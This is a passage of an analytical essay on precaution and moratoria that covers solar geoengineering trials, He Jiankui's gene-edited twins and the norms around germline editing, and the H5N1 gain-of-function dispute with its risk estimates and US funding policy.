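The decision is not legally binding, and the United States has never joined the convention. In 2012 the member governments noted that no single approach met basic criteria for effectiveness, safety and affordability. In 2016 they noted that very few of them had reported any measures to carry out the original decision, according to InforMEA's *Climate-related geoengineering*. In April 2026, the Council of the European Union called for a moratorium on deploying solar geoengineering to reinforce the 2010 one, according to a statement by the campaigner Mary Church in *Développements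 récents en géo-ingénierie solaire* (Church 2026). Church wants governments to ban the technology permanently.

### Three trials that stopped

In 2011, a group of British universities planned to pump about 150 litres of water up a hose to a balloon a kilometre high and spray it into the air. The trial, part of a project called SPICE, would have tested the equipment without affecting the climate. Campaigners objected that it was a first step toward deployment. The team cancelled it in 2012, citing the lack of agreed rules for such tests and a patent application for similar equipment by two people connected with the project. The laboratory and modelling work continued.

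Harvard University's SCoPEx project would have released 100 grams to 2 kilograms of calcium carbonate, the main ingredient of chalk, from a balloon in the stratosphere. David Keith, one of MacMynowski's co-authors, helped design the project. The researchers planned to fly the equipment over northern Sweden in 2021 without releasing anything. The Saami Council, which represents the Indigenous Sámi people, objected that nobody had consulted them. It also argued that the technology carried catastrophic risks, including termination shock, and could weaken efforts to cut emissions.

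Harvard's advisory committee recommended postponing the flight, and the university ended the project in March 2024. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* attributes the abandonment of the Swedish flight to organised resistance from Indigenous and environmental groups. The Saami Council's objections were mainly about consent and what the research might lead to, so a calculation showing that the flight was safe could not have answered them.

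In April 2024, researchers from the University of Washington began spraying sea salt particles from the deck of a retired aircraft carrier in Alameda, California. They wanted to see how the particles spread from a sprayer designed to brighten clouds. City officials learned the details only after the spraying had begun, and they halted it in May. Consultants hired by the city found no measurable health risk, but in June the city council voted unanimously against letting it resume.

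O'Loughlin and Visioni distinguish experiments that reduce uncertainty in climate models from feasibility tests, which show whether equipment works. SCoPEx was mainly intended as the first kind, while the SPICE and Alameda trials were mainly feasibility tests. Feasibility tests give people more reason to worry about a path to deployment, because their purpose is to make the technology work.

The line between research and developing the means of deployment is not always clear. Reflective's experiment would answer a question about droplets, but it would also require an aircraft modified to release sulfur dioxide in the stratosphere. Deployment would require millions of tonnes a year, far more than one aircraft could release, but the engineers would still gain relevant experience.

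### Bans, public programmes and private balloons

In 2022, a group of academics proposed an International Non-Use Agreement on Solar Geoengineering. They wanted governments to ban outdoor experiments and patents, stop funding development of the technology, and never deploy it. Hundreds of other academics have since signed it. They argue mainly that no fair system could govern such a powerful technology worldwide. Aarti Gupta, who helped launch the proposal, told Temple that the main questions are not technical (*Questa Road Map potrebbe aiutarci a decidere se implementare la geoingegneria solare*). Church reports that African ministers and small Pacific island states support the idea.

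In 2024, Tennessee banned releases intended to alter temperature, weather or sunlight, and Florida and Louisiana passed similar bans in 2025. Some supporters acted on the false belief that aircraft already secretly spray the population with chemicals. Such a ban can still prevent a real hazard, but the lawmakers were not weighing evidence about the monsoon or termination shock.

Britain has taken the opposite course. Its government-funded Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £56.8 million on a programme called Exploring Climate Cooling. According to ARIA, the programme includes five outdoor experiments: one on thickening Arctic sea ice, two on spraying seawater, one on giving clouds an electric charge, and one on mineral dust. Only the dust experiment is in the stratosphere. According to SRM360's *Natural Materials for Stratospheric Aerosol Injection*, a balloon will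 carry tiny samples up in a box, expose them for up to a few weeks, and bring them back without releasing any.

ARIA requires consultation with local communities and a review by an independent committee before any outdoor experiment. But the committee only advises, and ARIA's *Response to Oversight Committee* (2025) confirms that the agency's chief executive makes the final decision on funding. ARIA does not expect outdoor experiments in Britain before late 2027, and OKDiario's *The sky could become a climate shield* reports that the seawater trials will not begin before 2028. The British government says it opposes deployment but supports responsible research.

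Private companies have moved faster. Make Sunsets, a Californian start-up, began releasing balloons filled with sulfur dioxide over Mexico in 2022 and sells "cooling credits" to pay for them. The Mexican government responded with a ban. LatestLY's *Why Scientists Warn of Privately Funded Geoengineering* gives a total of 213 balloons so far. Geoengineering Monitor's *Geoengineering the stratosphere* gives about 1.7 kilograms per balloon, which makes the total less than half a tonne, far too little to affect the climate.

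Stardust Solutions, an Israeli-American company, has raised $60 million and hopes to win government contracts for deployment. POST estimates that research on solar geoengineering received about $340 million in total from 2007 to 2025, half of it public money. *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (Heatmap News, 2026) reports that more than 250 people met in Reykjavik in October 2026 to discuss deliberate intervention in the climate. They remained divided over money, governance and deployment.

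### Does a trial lead to deployment?

The argument against harmless trials is that each one makes the next easier to justify. Engineers improve the equipment, organisations come to depend on the funding, and people grow used to the idea. In 2025 the climate scientists Raymond Pierrehumbert and Michael Mann raised a related objection to ARIA's programme. They warned that even small trials might develop technology that a reckless leader could use on a large scale, while leaving the important questions about deployment unanswered. O’Loughlin and Visioni reply that this overlooks trials meant to improve models. Their reply answers the objection that nothing useful is learned from trials, but not the worry about who might use the results.

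Supporters of research argue that a ban would also be dangerous. If heatwaves or crop failures became severe enough, a government might begin injection anyway, with poorer models and no experience of measuring the particles. ARIA's oversight committee wrote in *A note on the announcement of Exploring Climate Cooling R&D Creators* (2025) that any decision to develop, use or ban these methods should be as well informed as possible. Collingridge's problem applies here too, since a trial provides knowledge while the technology is still easy to stop, but may also create interests that later make it hard to stop.

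Both arguments describe a mechanism rather than a bare possibility, but the evidence for each is thin. SPICE, SCoPEx and the Alameda trial did not lead to deployment, but their organisers never completed them, so they are weak evidence of what completed trials would lead to. Opponents can fairly claim credit for stopping the process early. Make Sunsets began selling its credits without waiting for this research, which suggests that blocking university trials does not stop everyone else. The company might have started even if Harvard had flown its balloon.

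Whether a reckless actor could cool the planet alone is also disputed. Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports a researcher's finding that rogue players are unlikely to take control of the Earth's temperature. If so, both sides have less to fear from them, including supporters of trials who say open research is needed to keep ahead of secretive groups. In *Planetary Power*, Lazard (2026) is concerned instead about states and companies that increasingly seek a strategic advantage from the technology while governance lags.

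In 2016, Christine Merk and two colleagues published an experiment that tested one part of the moral hazard argument. More than 650 people in Germany could spend money on reducing emissions. Those who had first learned about aerosol injection spent more than those who had not, apparently because they found the idea threatening. This is evidence against the simplest version of the argument, but it concerns individuals who had just read about the technology, and a government under pressure from its oil industry might react differently to a successful trial.

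Three crisis simulations that ARIA funded are the closest thing to a test of how governments would behave. ARIA's *Who decides?* (2026) describes how 35 academics, officials and campaigners played governments and other actors negotiating over aerosol injection. They could not agree on rules in any of the simulations. Players representing states used the lack of an agreed line between research and deployment to protect experiments at home. Role-play is only suggestive evidence, but the results support the worry that a government could describe an early deployment as research.

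Reflective tries to prevent this by putting "gates" between the phases of its plan. Before each larger release, independent reviewers would judge the evidence against criteria set in advance. If the evidence fell short, researchers would have to repeat the work or end the programme. Gruener says that Reflective should not set the final criteria or decide whether researchers have met them. No international body yet has the authority to do either, or to stop a government that went ahead without meeting the criteria.

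## A first use against the norm: human germline editing

Nobody knows how well an informal norm against large-scale geoengineering would hold. Human germline editing has tested a similar norm once. In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited when they were embryos. Chinese rules forbade this, and the organisers of an international summit had called it irresponsible three years earlier. A single case can show that a breach is possible and how it came about, but it is a poor guide to how often breaches will happen.

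### Editing an embryo and starting a pregnancy

Gene editing changes DNA at a chosen place in a living cell. The most widely used tool, CRISPR-Cas9, uses a strand of RNA to guide a DNA-cutting protein to a matching sequence. When doctors edit a patient's blood cells, the change affects only that patient. Germline editing alters eggs, sperm or early embryos, so a child who developed from them could carry the change in every cell and pass it on.

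Most work on edited human embryos stops in the laboratory. Patients undergoing in vitro fertilisation (IVF) donate embryos, which researchers edit and study for a few days. Most countries that allow this set a limit of 14 days, according to *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* (Hunt, 2026). Someone who wanted a child could edit an embryo in the same way, but a doctor would then transfer it to a woman's womb, which is a routine procedure in any fertility clinic.

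People objected to changing the human germline long before it was practical. A medical opinion from 1996, quoted in CBHD's *CRISPR Update*, advised limiting genetic treatment to cells that patients do not pass on, because germline changes might have unpredictable and irreversible results. In 2014, the bioethicist Tetsuya Ishii found laws or guidelines against germline editing in 29 of the 39 countries he reviewed.

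### The norms before 2018

In 2014, Chinese researchers reported the birth of monkeys from edited embryos, and by early 2015 there were rumours that someone had edited human embryos. Two groups of scientists responded within a week of each other in March.

Edward Lanphier, Fyodor Urnov and three colleagues asked scientists not to modify human embryos even for research. Scientific American's *DNA Editing of Human Embryos Alarms Scientists* reports their fears that others would exploit the research for non-medical purposes and that a public outcry would hinder treatments for existing patients. Lanphier and Urnov worked for a company that was developing such treatments, so they had a commercial reason to avoid a backlash.

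The other group published *A Prudent Path Forward* (Baltimore, Berg and colleagues, 2015), whose 18 authors included two organisers of the 1975 Asilomar conference. They wanted to "strongly discourage" any attempt to produce a child while public discussion continued, but they encouraged laboratory research because nobody could make an informed decision about clinical use without it.

In *Germ-line editing*, Gyngell, Douglas and Savulescu rejected Lanphier's appeal. They pointed out that many technologies, including IVF, had unpredictable effects on future generations when doctors introduced them, so unpredictability alone is a weak reason for a ban. However, IVF does not deliberately write a new sequence into DNA that descendants may inherit.

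The first published gene-editing experiment on human embryos appeared that April. Chinese researchers injected 86 embryos that could not have developed into children, hoping to correct a mutation that causes a serious blood disease. They found the intended change in only four.

In December 2015, scientists met in Washington for the first international summit on human gene editing. The organisers' statement, *On Human Gene Editing* (National Academies, 2015), said it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo "unless and until" researchers had resolved the safety issues and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate. The statement did not say who would decide whether there was such a consensus.

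Fourteen months later, a committee of the American academies took a more permissive line. Its members concluded that clinical trials could go ahead in future under seven criteria, which the academies summarised in *With Stringent Oversight, Heritable Human Genome Editing Could Be Allowed* (2017):

- no reasonable alternative
- a gene that convincingly causes, or strongly predisposes people to, a serious disease
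- credible data on risks and benefits
- rigorous oversight during the trial
- plans to follow several generations
- continued reassessment, with input from the public
- reliable ways to prevent other uses.

The committee said that caution "does not mean prohibition". *Committee Says Human Genome Editing Ethically Permissible* (2017) described this as the clearest break from earlier norms. In *Reproductive genome editing and the U.S. National Academies Report*, critics argued that the committee's criteria were so vague that they would do little to limit germline editing.

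The committee had also replaced consensus with public input. The American Society of Human Genetics likewise asked for a transparent process to gather and incorporate the views of those affected. Public input is a much weaker condition than consensus, because a government can consult people and still go ahead when most of them object.

### He Jiankui's experiment

He Jiankui, of the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, recruited couples in which the man had HIV and the woman did not, and set out to disable a gene called CCR5 in their embryos. HIV usually needs the protein made by this gene to enter white blood cells. Some people of European descent inherit two copies of a variant called CCR5-Δ32, which is missing 32 letters of DNA, and most strains of HIV cannot infect them.

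Wang and Yang (2019), both gene-editing researchers in China, examined the data that He Jiankui presented in Hong Kong three days after the news broke. In *Gene-edited babies*, they found no sound medical reason for the experiment. Fertility clinics can already prevent a father from passing on HIV, and most people can protect themselves later by avoiding exposure.

The experiment also did not reproduce the natural variant. He Jiankui's team cut the gene and let each cell repair the break, which tends to add or remove a few letters at random. One twin, known as Lulu, had one copy of the gene missing 15 letters and one normal copy, so she probably gained little or no resistance to HIV. In the other twin, Nana, both copies appeared to have changed, but neither change was Δ32. Nobody knew how either girl's version would affect her health.

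A further problem was mosaicism, which means that an embryo contains a mixture of cells with different edits, or of edited and unedited cells. It happens when the editing tool goes on working after the embryo has begun to divide. Before choosing embryos, the team removed three to five cells from each one and sequenced their DNA. If Lulu's cells had all been alike, her sample would have contained two versions of the gene. According to *Ethical considerations of gene editing and genetic selection*, it seems to have come from three kinds of cell:

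- cells with two normal copies
- cells with one normal copy and one missing 15 letters
- cells with one normal copy and one with a large insertion.

Nana's sample contained three alterations instead of two, and the tissues collected at birth also looked mosaic. Wang and Yang read the birth data as showing only two versions of the gene in each girl's samples, but thought the team had disclosed too little for a firm conclusion. No one has published an independent examination of the girls that could settle whether they are mosaic.

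A cleaner result from the embryos would not have been enough, because testing a few cells cannot show what the others contain. The team also looked for unintended edits elsewhere in the DNA by growing a stem cell line from one edited embryo. Cells pick up new mutations as they grow in a dish, so Wang and Yang said the team should have compared several lines from edited and unedited embryos.

### The rules he broke and the people who knew

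Chinese guidelines already prohibited using edited embryos to have children, as *Genome editing with the CRISPR‐Cas system* notes. In January 2019, provincial investigators reported that He Jiankui had forged his ethical approval. They also found that he had arranged for others to give blood in place of some volunteers, because China did not allow people with HIV to use assisted reproduction.

In December 2019, a court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. Two colleagues received lighter sentences. The court convicted them of practising medicine illegally, since China had no specific crime of implanting an edited embryo. It also confirmed that a third gene-edited child had been born, to another couple.

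Several American scientists had known something of the plan. Matthew Porteus of Stanford University had served on the 2017 committee and was helping to organise the Hong Kong summit. Porteus later said that He Jiankui had told him about the plan early in 2018 and that he had tried to dissuade him. The Nobel laureate Craig Mello learned of the pregnancy by e-mail that April and replied that he disapproved. Neither is known to have alerted the authorities. No international body existed to receive such a warning, and a scientist in California might understandably not have known whom to contact in Shenzhen.

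He Jiankui reportedly cited the American academies' 2017 report as support in his application for ethical approval. But his experiment failed nearly all of the report's seven criteria, including the first, which required that there be no alternatives, so the committee's vagueness cannot explain his decision. The change in wording from "irresponsible" to "could be permitted" may still have led him to expect a warmer reception than he got.

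### What researchers learned later

The first alarming result after the experiment turned out to be wrong. In June 2019, Xinzhu Wei and Rasmus Nielsen of the University of California, Berkeley, analysed records from more than 400,000 British volunteers and reported that people with two copies of Δ32 had a 21% higher death rate than other people. Newspapers presented this as evidence that He Jiankui had shortened the twins' lives.

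The genetic test that Wei and Nielsen relied on had missed some people with two copies, which made such people look rarer than they were. Other researchers found no effect on survival when they measured the variant more reliably, and Wei and Nielsen retracted the paper that October. The result would have revealed little about the twins anyway, because neither girl has Δ32. The episode also shows how hard it is to measure a single gene's effect over a whole life, even when thousands of people already carry the variant.

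Laboratory work on embryos produced stronger evidence of danger. In 2017, a group led by Shoukhrat Mitalipov in Oregon had reported a surprisingly clean repair. The researchers cut the faulty copy of a heart gene inherited from the father, and in many embryos they found only the mother's normal version. They concluded that the embryos had repaired the cut using her copy as a template.

Dietrich Egli of Columbia University and others proposed that the father's copy might instead have disappeared, which would give the same test result. In 2020, Egli's group tested this with embryos that had inherited a mutation for blindness on chromosome 6. About half of the breaks remained unrepaired after the cut, and the embryos often lost part or all of the father's chromosome, so an embryo that appeared fully corrected could in fact be severely damaged.

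Baltimore and colleagues had mentioned unintended damage at the target only in general terms, but their rule against pregnancies still protected people from it. Researchers could discover the damage because the rule allowed laboratory work. Under Lanphier's stricter proposal, they would have had to find it some other way. This illustrates Randall's point that a precaution is easier to justify when people can go on learning while it is in force.

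Newer tools reduce this danger. Base editing changes one letter of DNA without cutting both strands. In 2026, Egli's group and another led by Kathy Niakan at the University of Cambridge used it on human embryos and found a lower risk of damage to chromosomes. But Hunt reports that both groups still found mosaic embryos and some unintended edits elsewhere. Egli said the field was still at an early stage, with many steps left.

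### A moratorium or a pathway

Criticism of He Jiankui was almost universal, according to *Getting serious about the challenge of regulating germline gene therapy*, but scientists disagreed about what to do next. In the National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018), the organisers of the Hong Kong summit called the experiment irresponsible but said it was time to define a "translational pathway", a set of steps and standards that could lead to clinical trials.

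In March 2019, Eric Lander, Emmanuelle Charpentier, Feng Zhang and 15 others asked for a moratorium on clinical use of germline editing. They suggested a fixed period of perhaps five years. After that, a country could permit a particular use if it announced its intention, spent about two years discussing it with other countries, and judged that its citizens broadly agreed. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* notes that they supported laboratory research on the germline.

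Daley and colleagues (2019) had already argued, in response to earlier calls for a moratorium or an outright ban, that halting research and deliberation would be unwise. This is a sound objection to a total ban, but Lander's group proposed to halt neither research nor deliberation. Other opponents said that a moratorium would not stop someone who already ignored the rules, and that it would be difficult to lift. The first objection applies to almost any law, while the second is stronger, although limiting the moratorium to a fixed period would partly address it.

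*Heritable Human Genome Editing*, a 2020 report by an international commission for the National Academies and the Royal Society, set out a pathway to clinical use. It said that nobody should attempt a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers could reliably make precise changes without unwanted ones. It recommended limiting the first uses to serious single-gene diseases, in couples with little or no chance of having an unaffected child genetically related to both partners. The commission left most of the wider social questions to others.

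The World Health Organization's 2021 framework for governing gene editing recommended an international registry of trials and a confidential way to report suspected violations, which people like Mello could have used. The WHO cannot force governments to adopt either. At a third summit, held in London in March 2023, the organisers said that germline editing for reproduction remained unacceptable at that time.

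National laws were already stricter than these statements. In 2020, the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and three colleagues published a survey of policies in 106 countries. They found that 75 prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, five of them with possible exceptions, and that none expressly permitted it. In 2021, China made the practice a crime punishable by up to seven years in prison.

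In May 2025, three organisations representing researchers and companies in gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year moratorium on human germline editing. One was the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, which Lanphier chaired when he made his 2015 appeal. The three organisations' members still had an interest in protecting treatments for existing patients, but the embryo experiments had given them much better evidence of danger.

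### What became of societal consensus

The official statements remained cautious about safety after 2015, but they required less and less agreement from the public.

| Statement | On starting a pregnancy | The public's part |
|---|---|---|
| First summit, 2015 | Irresponsible unless two conditions hold | Broad societal consensus |
| American academies, 2017 | Possible in future under strict criteria | Continuing input |
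| Second summit, 2018 | Irresponsible for now, but time to plan a pathway | "attention to societal effects" |
| Lander's group, 2019 | None for a fixed period | Broad consensus within the country concerned |
| International commission, 2020 | None until edits are reliably precise | Extensive dialogue before a country decides |
| Third summit, 2023 | Unacceptable for now | Continued discussion |

The argument for requiring consensus is that evidence of safety would not resolve every objection. Some people fear that wealthy parents would buy advantages for their children, or that disabled people would face more prejudice, and a perfectly accurate editing tool would not remove either concern. The 2015 organisers also pointed out that an inherited change would not stay within one country.

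However, a demand for consensus can become a permanent veto if nobody explains how to recognise consensus. Lander's group said that consensus did not have to be unanimous and left national authorities to judge whether it existed, which is workable but lets a government find the consensus it wants. Surveys cannot settle the question either. Hunt describes a recent poll in which majorities in Britain, the Netherlands and Spain supported some editing of embryos, but such answers depend heavily on the purpose mentioned in the question. People who want to prohibit superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, have since proposed a similar pair of conditions, scientific consensus on safety and strong public support.

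### Companies that want to change the rule

By 2025, several American start-ups hoped to edit embryos for reproduction. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* names Bootstrap Bio, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders, one of whom, Cathy Tie, started Origin Genomics. According to NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026), Origin extracts stem cells from donated embryos and tests editing tools on them. Tie hopes to gather enough data to persuade Congress to lift its restriction.

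The American restriction is unusually indirect. Congress forbids the Food and Drug Administration to spend money reviewing applications for germline editing, rather than making the editing itself a crime. Nobody can lawfully begin a trial without that review. Congress has to renew the provision in each year's budget, so it could lapse without any formal decision that editing is safe.

Tie says that editing could help hundreds of millions of people with inherited diseases. Far fewer would need it, because most couples at risk can already use IVF and choose an embryo without the mutation. If one parent has a single copy of a dominant mutation, which causes disease even when the other copy is normal, each embryo has a 50% chance of not inheriting it. With five embryos, the chance that all of them inherit the mutation is about 3%. But some couples produce few embryos, and some pregnancies fail.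 NPR describes a couple who went through several rounds of IVF to avoid passing on a hereditary cancer syndrome, obtained one unaffected embryo, and lost the pregnancy. They have since donated three affected embryos to Origin and invested in the company.

Robin Lovell-Badge, a British biologist who joined Daley in opposing a moratorium, fears that Origin is moving too fast and offering false hope. Urnov, who signed Lanphier's appeal in 2015, suspects that such companies want to improve babies rather than prevent disease. Tie denies this. Alta Charo, who co-chaired the 2017 committee, worries that clinics will open wherever the rules are weakest.

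In January 2026, Holod's *Китайский «доктор Франкенштейн» назвал лидера в области генной инженерии* described new Chinese rules that forbid altering the DNA of human reproductive cells but seem to leave room for some research. He Jiankui, who left prison in 2022, called the rules a sign that China was opening up. He has not apologised and says that people were not ready for his work.

### Does precaution support a ban?

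In *Germline gene editing and the precautionary principle* (2020), Julian Koplin, Christopher Gyngell and Julian Savulescu object that people who invoke precaution tend to count only the risks of editing, although unedited genes also cause suffering and early death. They prefer a version of the principle that gives priority to keeping people above a decent level of well-being. That version does not support a blanket ban, and it could favour editing that prevents a severe disease.

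Their argument works better against a permanent ban than against the present restrictions. A couple who cannot edit an embryo can still avoid giving birth to a sick child by screening embryos, using a donor's egg or sperm, or adopting. Waiting therefore mainly affects parents who want a child genetically related to both of them, while a failed edit would harm the child. The parents' loss is real but not a comparable harm, so a temporary ban passes Steel's test of consistency.

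### How much one violation can show

The norm did not prevent the first attempt. Breaking it carried no specific penalty, and the people who heard about the plan had no obvious way to report it. A determined scientist needed only a few colleagues and access to a fertility clinic. At least one capable person may also ignore a similar norm against another technology.

The norm did not collapse afterwards either. In 2019, the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov announced plans to implant edited embryos to prevent inherited deafness. Russia's health ministry called this premature, and he is not known to have gone ahead. Nearly eight years after the twins' birth, nobody has confirmed a case outside He Jiankui's experiment. This is encouraging but not conclusive. The twins became known largely because He Jiankui wanted recognition, and someone who wanted secrecy could have avoided notice.

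On balance, the prohibition is stronger in law than it was in 2018, especially in China, but probably weaker as a principle. The 2015 organisers treated public agreement as a requirement, while later official bodies mostly discussed how to proceed once the technique was accurate enough. This change began in 2017, so the violation did not cause it.

The experiment provides very little evidence about safety. He Jiankui says that all three children are healthy, but even if a careful study confirmed this, the risk could still lie anywhere in a wide range. If editing seriously harmed 63% of children, there would still be about a 5% chance that all three were healthy. The three may also have different edits, and some harms might appear only in middle age or in the next generation.

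A proper trial would need many more births. As the ethicist Laurie Zoloth told Hunt, nobody can test a pregnancy without an actual pregnancy and a child. Animal and embryo studies can show that a method is too dangerous to try, as they did for the tool He Jiankui used, but not that it is safe over a human lifetime. So the first children born in any future trial would still be part of an experiment they had not agreed to.

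## Building a hazard in order to prove it

The most convincing proof of a hazard may require someone to create it, a problem known as the demonstration dilemma. When virologists make a more dangerous virus to show that such a virus is possible, an accident could harm people anywhere. In a germline trial, by contrast, the first children would bear most of the risk.

A simple rule covers the choice. Researchers should build the hazard only if the expected benefit of what they learn exceeds the probability of escape times the harm an escape would do:

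q × V > p × H

On the left, V is how much good a better decision would do, and q is the chance that the result leads someone to make that decision. On the right, p is the probability of escape and H is the harm. "Escape" has to include theft, and copying by anyone who reads the published results.

Suppose an experiment has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an accident that kills 20 million people, for an expected loss of 2,000 lives. Proof of the hazard would save 100,000 lives if it persuaded governments to prepare. If the chance of persuading them is 10%, the expected benefit is 10,000 lives and the rule allows the experiment, but at 1% the benefit falls to 1,000 lives and the rule forbids it. The proof saves no lives if governments are already preparing or would ignore any result.

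A safer proxy can also rule out a dangerous experiment. If a harmless experiment had a 9% chance of persuading the same governments, the dangerous one would add only one percentage point. That would save an expected 1,000 lives against an expected loss of 2,000, so the rule would forbid an experiment it would otherwise have allowed. The polyoma experiments were a proxy of this kind, because they used a mouse virus to answer a question about human viruses.

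### The ferret experiments

By 2011, the bird flu virus H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. Some virologists doubted that it ever could. That year two research groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers commonly use to study human influenza.

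*The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) recounts how American officials then asked an advisory board on biosecurity to review both papers before publication. The board first recommended leaving out details that could help someone misuse the work. In March 2012 it reversed itself, voting unanimously to publish a revised version of one paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish the other.

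In January 2012, the lead researchers and 37 colleagues announced a voluntary moratorium on experiments that could make H5N1 spread more easily between mammals. They planned to pause for 60 days, but the moratorium lasted a year. Unlike the biologists of 1974, who had halted their work before doing the experiments that worried them most, the virologists had already made the viruses, so their moratorium could only delay further experiments.

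### Two estimates of the risk

In 2014, American government laboratories reported that they had shipped live anthrax by mistake, found forgotten vials of smallpox, and contaminated a mild flu virus with H5N1. These incidents showed that leading laboratories make mistakes, although none involved enhanced viruses. That October the White House paused funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals.

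*Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014) supported the pause with a rough calculation. American high-containment laboratories had reported 4 accidental infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, about 0.2% per laboratory per year. In models, one infected worker had a 5% to 60% chance of starting a global outbreak. Multiplying the two gives a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic for each year a laboratory does the work.

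Past flu pandemics infected 24% to 38% of the world's population, and Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed that between 1% and 60% of those infected would die. *Erratum for Lipsitch and Inglesby, Moratorium on Research* (2015) corrects the resulting death toll to between 20 million and 1.6 billion. This gives 2,000 to 1.6 million expected deaths per laboratory-year.

In January 2015, Fouchier replied in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* with a calculation for his own laboratory. He concluded that a worker's infection would spread to others less than once in 33 billion years.

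| Step | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental infections | 4 in 2,044 laboratory-years | None of the 4 involved a virus, so less than 1 in 70,000 years of one person's work |
| Effect of safety measures on infection | Mentioned but not counted | Sealed cabinets and training cut the risk tenfold, vaccination about threefold, antiviral drugs fivefold |
| Chance that an infected worker starts an outbreak | 5% to 60% | At most 3 in 100,000, because the worker would shed less virus, go into quarantine, and carry a virus adapted to ferrets |
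| Result | 0.01% to 0.1% a year | Less than once in 33 billion years, with ten people working there |

Fouchier was right that figures from ordinary laboratories probably overstate the risk in one with airtight cabinets and vaccinated staff. But he based much of his own figure on assumptions. He had no measurement of how much the cabinets and training reduced the risk, so he assumed a factor of ten, which he considered conservative.

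He also inferred too much from the absence of viral infections. In *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"* (2015), Lipsitch and Inglesby pointed out that even if no accidents are observed, the true rate could be as high as 3 divided by the number of laboratory-years observed. For 2,044 laboratory-years that is about 0.15%, not much lower than the 0.2% they had started from. They added that workers had caught viruses in high-containment laboratories in other countries, including China, Singapore and Britain, and that many infections go unreported.

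Another weakness of Fouchier's calculation is that it multiplies the protections together, although some of them can fail for the same reason. A worker gets antiviral drugs and goes into quarantine only if somebody notices the exposure. By Fouchier's figures, these two measures together reduce the risk by a factor of 500. If one exposure in 100 went unnoticed, the risk would be about six times what he calculated.

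The risk would still be minute if it were six times higher, so the larger doubt is whether the whole argument is sound. Suppose there is a 1% chance that it is badly flawed, and that in that case the true risk is Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest figure, 0.01% a year. By the formula that Ord and colleagues applied to colliders, the overall risk is then about one in a million a year, more than 30,000 times Fouchier's estimate. Multiplying that by 20 million deaths gives 20 expected deaths a year. A useful enough experiment could justify this risk, so the decision also depends on the benefits.

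### What the proof was worth

Some supporters of the ferret experiments thought their most valuable result was definitive proof that a few mutations could make H5N1 spread between mammals. No safer experiment could have proved this as directly. But Lipsitch and Inglesby found no evidence that the proof had affected preparations for an H5N1 pandemic. Some governments had already been stockpiling vaccine, and Peter Palese, a prominent sceptic, still considered the question open because ferrets differ from people. If Lipsitch and Inglesby were right, q was close to zero for this purpose. However, both opposed the research, and they made this judgement only two years after it was published.

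Defenders claimed the research had other benefits, such as helping health agencies decide which bird viruses to make vaccines against. Lipsitch and Inglesby answered that a mutation can have different effects in different viruses. One mutation that researchers had treated as a warning sign appeared in some samples of the 2009 pandemic virus but did not make it more severe or more transmissible.

Fouchier defended the safety of his work by arguing that a virus adapted to ferrets probably would not spread as well between people. If so, an accident would do less harm, but the experiment is also weaker evidence that H5N1 could cause a human pandemic. He maintained that ferrets remain useful for studying how airborne transmission works. That is a reasonable claim about basic biology, but a less dangerous virus might work just as well for that research.

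In *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014), Lipsitch and Galvani appealed to the Nuremberg Code, the rules for experiments on human subjects that followed the trials of Nazi doctors. They took it to mean that an experiment may endanger human life only if its benefits are large enough and no safer method can provide them. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of the dispute, explains that they count only the benefits beyond what safer research would provide. Klotz (2015), in *Comments on Fouchier's calculation of risk and elapsed time for escape*, wanted the work confined to a few exceptionally secure laboratories or redesigned to avoid making a live, airborne virus.

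### American policy from 2013 to 2026

In 2013, the American health department had already set conditions for funding H5N1 experiments. Researchers had to show that no safer method could answer their question and that the virus could arise through natural evolution. Epstein calls the second condition the "No Blue Sky" principle and considers it the most important. If a pathogen would never appear unless somebody built it, studying it protects people only from the research itself. A mirror bacterium would fail the second condition because it could not arise through natural evolution.

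A broader version in 2017 required the pathogen to be a credible source of a future human pandemic, and a deliberately made pathogen could qualify. The health department adopted this version that December and ended its part of the funding pause. Over the next seven years, the department reviewed only four proposals. It approved two with changes, funded the less dangerous part of a third, and rejected the fourth.

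That number is surprisingly low, given that 63 of 361 biosafety professionals in a survey said their institutions did research that might create such pathogens. Epstein thinks either the respondents misunderstood the definition or most of the research escaped review. A funding condition cannot prevent much if researchers rarely recognise that it applies to them.

The government published a new policy in 2024 that did not include the No Blue Sky principle. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but the day before, the White House ordered that it be replaced or revised within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came more than ten months after that deadline.

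The 2026 policy bans federal funding for experiments that make a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways, such as by helping it spread or resist treatment, if the result could seriously harm society. The ban covers creating mirror organisms. An independent body will review borderline proposals and recommend whether to fund them. The decision rule still partly applies despite the ban, because under a footnote to the definition, officials are supposed to weigh any contribution to vaccines and treatments against the possible harm.

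The policy does not ban most design work done only on computers, or privately funded experiments, which would take further legal action to ban. Agencies have 180 days to write their own guidance. An earlier suspension of federally funded work stays in force until the new system is ready.

### Model organisms in AI

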